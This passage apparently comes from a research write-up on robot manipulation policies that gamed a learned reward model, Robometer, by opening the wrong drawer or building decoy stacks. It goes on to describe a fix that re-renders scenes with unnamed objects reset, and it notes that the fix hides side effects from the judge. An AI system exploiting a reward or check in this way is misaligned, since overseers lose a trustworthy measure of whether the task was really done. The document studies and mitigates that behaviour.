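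### Putting the other objects back

Training less does not solve the problem, because wrong-drawer openings had already started to rise at the earliest checkpoint. Subtracting the other drawer's score from the requested drawer's score does not solve it either, because Robometer barely distinguishes the two instructions. A separate classifier trained on simulator labels to recognise success worked, but it needs labels for each new task.

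Luo and colleagues found a way to reduce the credit Robometer gives for opening the wrong drawer. After each simulated attempt, a program restores the recorded scene for each of the eight images, moves every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, and renders the images again for Robometer to score. If the robot wrongly opened the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its original position, so the robot gets no credit for moving it. The average score for wrong-drawer openings fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27, while successes stayed at 0.61.

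Policies trained on the re-rendered images succeeded about as often as those trained on true completion, and opened the wrong drawer about as rarely. On the physical arm, they opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original Robometer reward. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. Rendering the images again without resetting the objects did not help, so the improvement came from the reset.

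A cruder rule, which gives no reward if any other object moves more than a millimetre, made the robot much worse. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer at least that far. The rule therefore gave no reward for nearly all of them, and successes fell to 25 out of 512 attempts.

The repair needs a simulator during training and an instruction that names every object the robot should move. It also hides side effects from the judge. A robot that opened the right drawer but knocked over a glass could earn the same score as one that left the glass standing, because the program would set the glass upright before Robometer scored the images.
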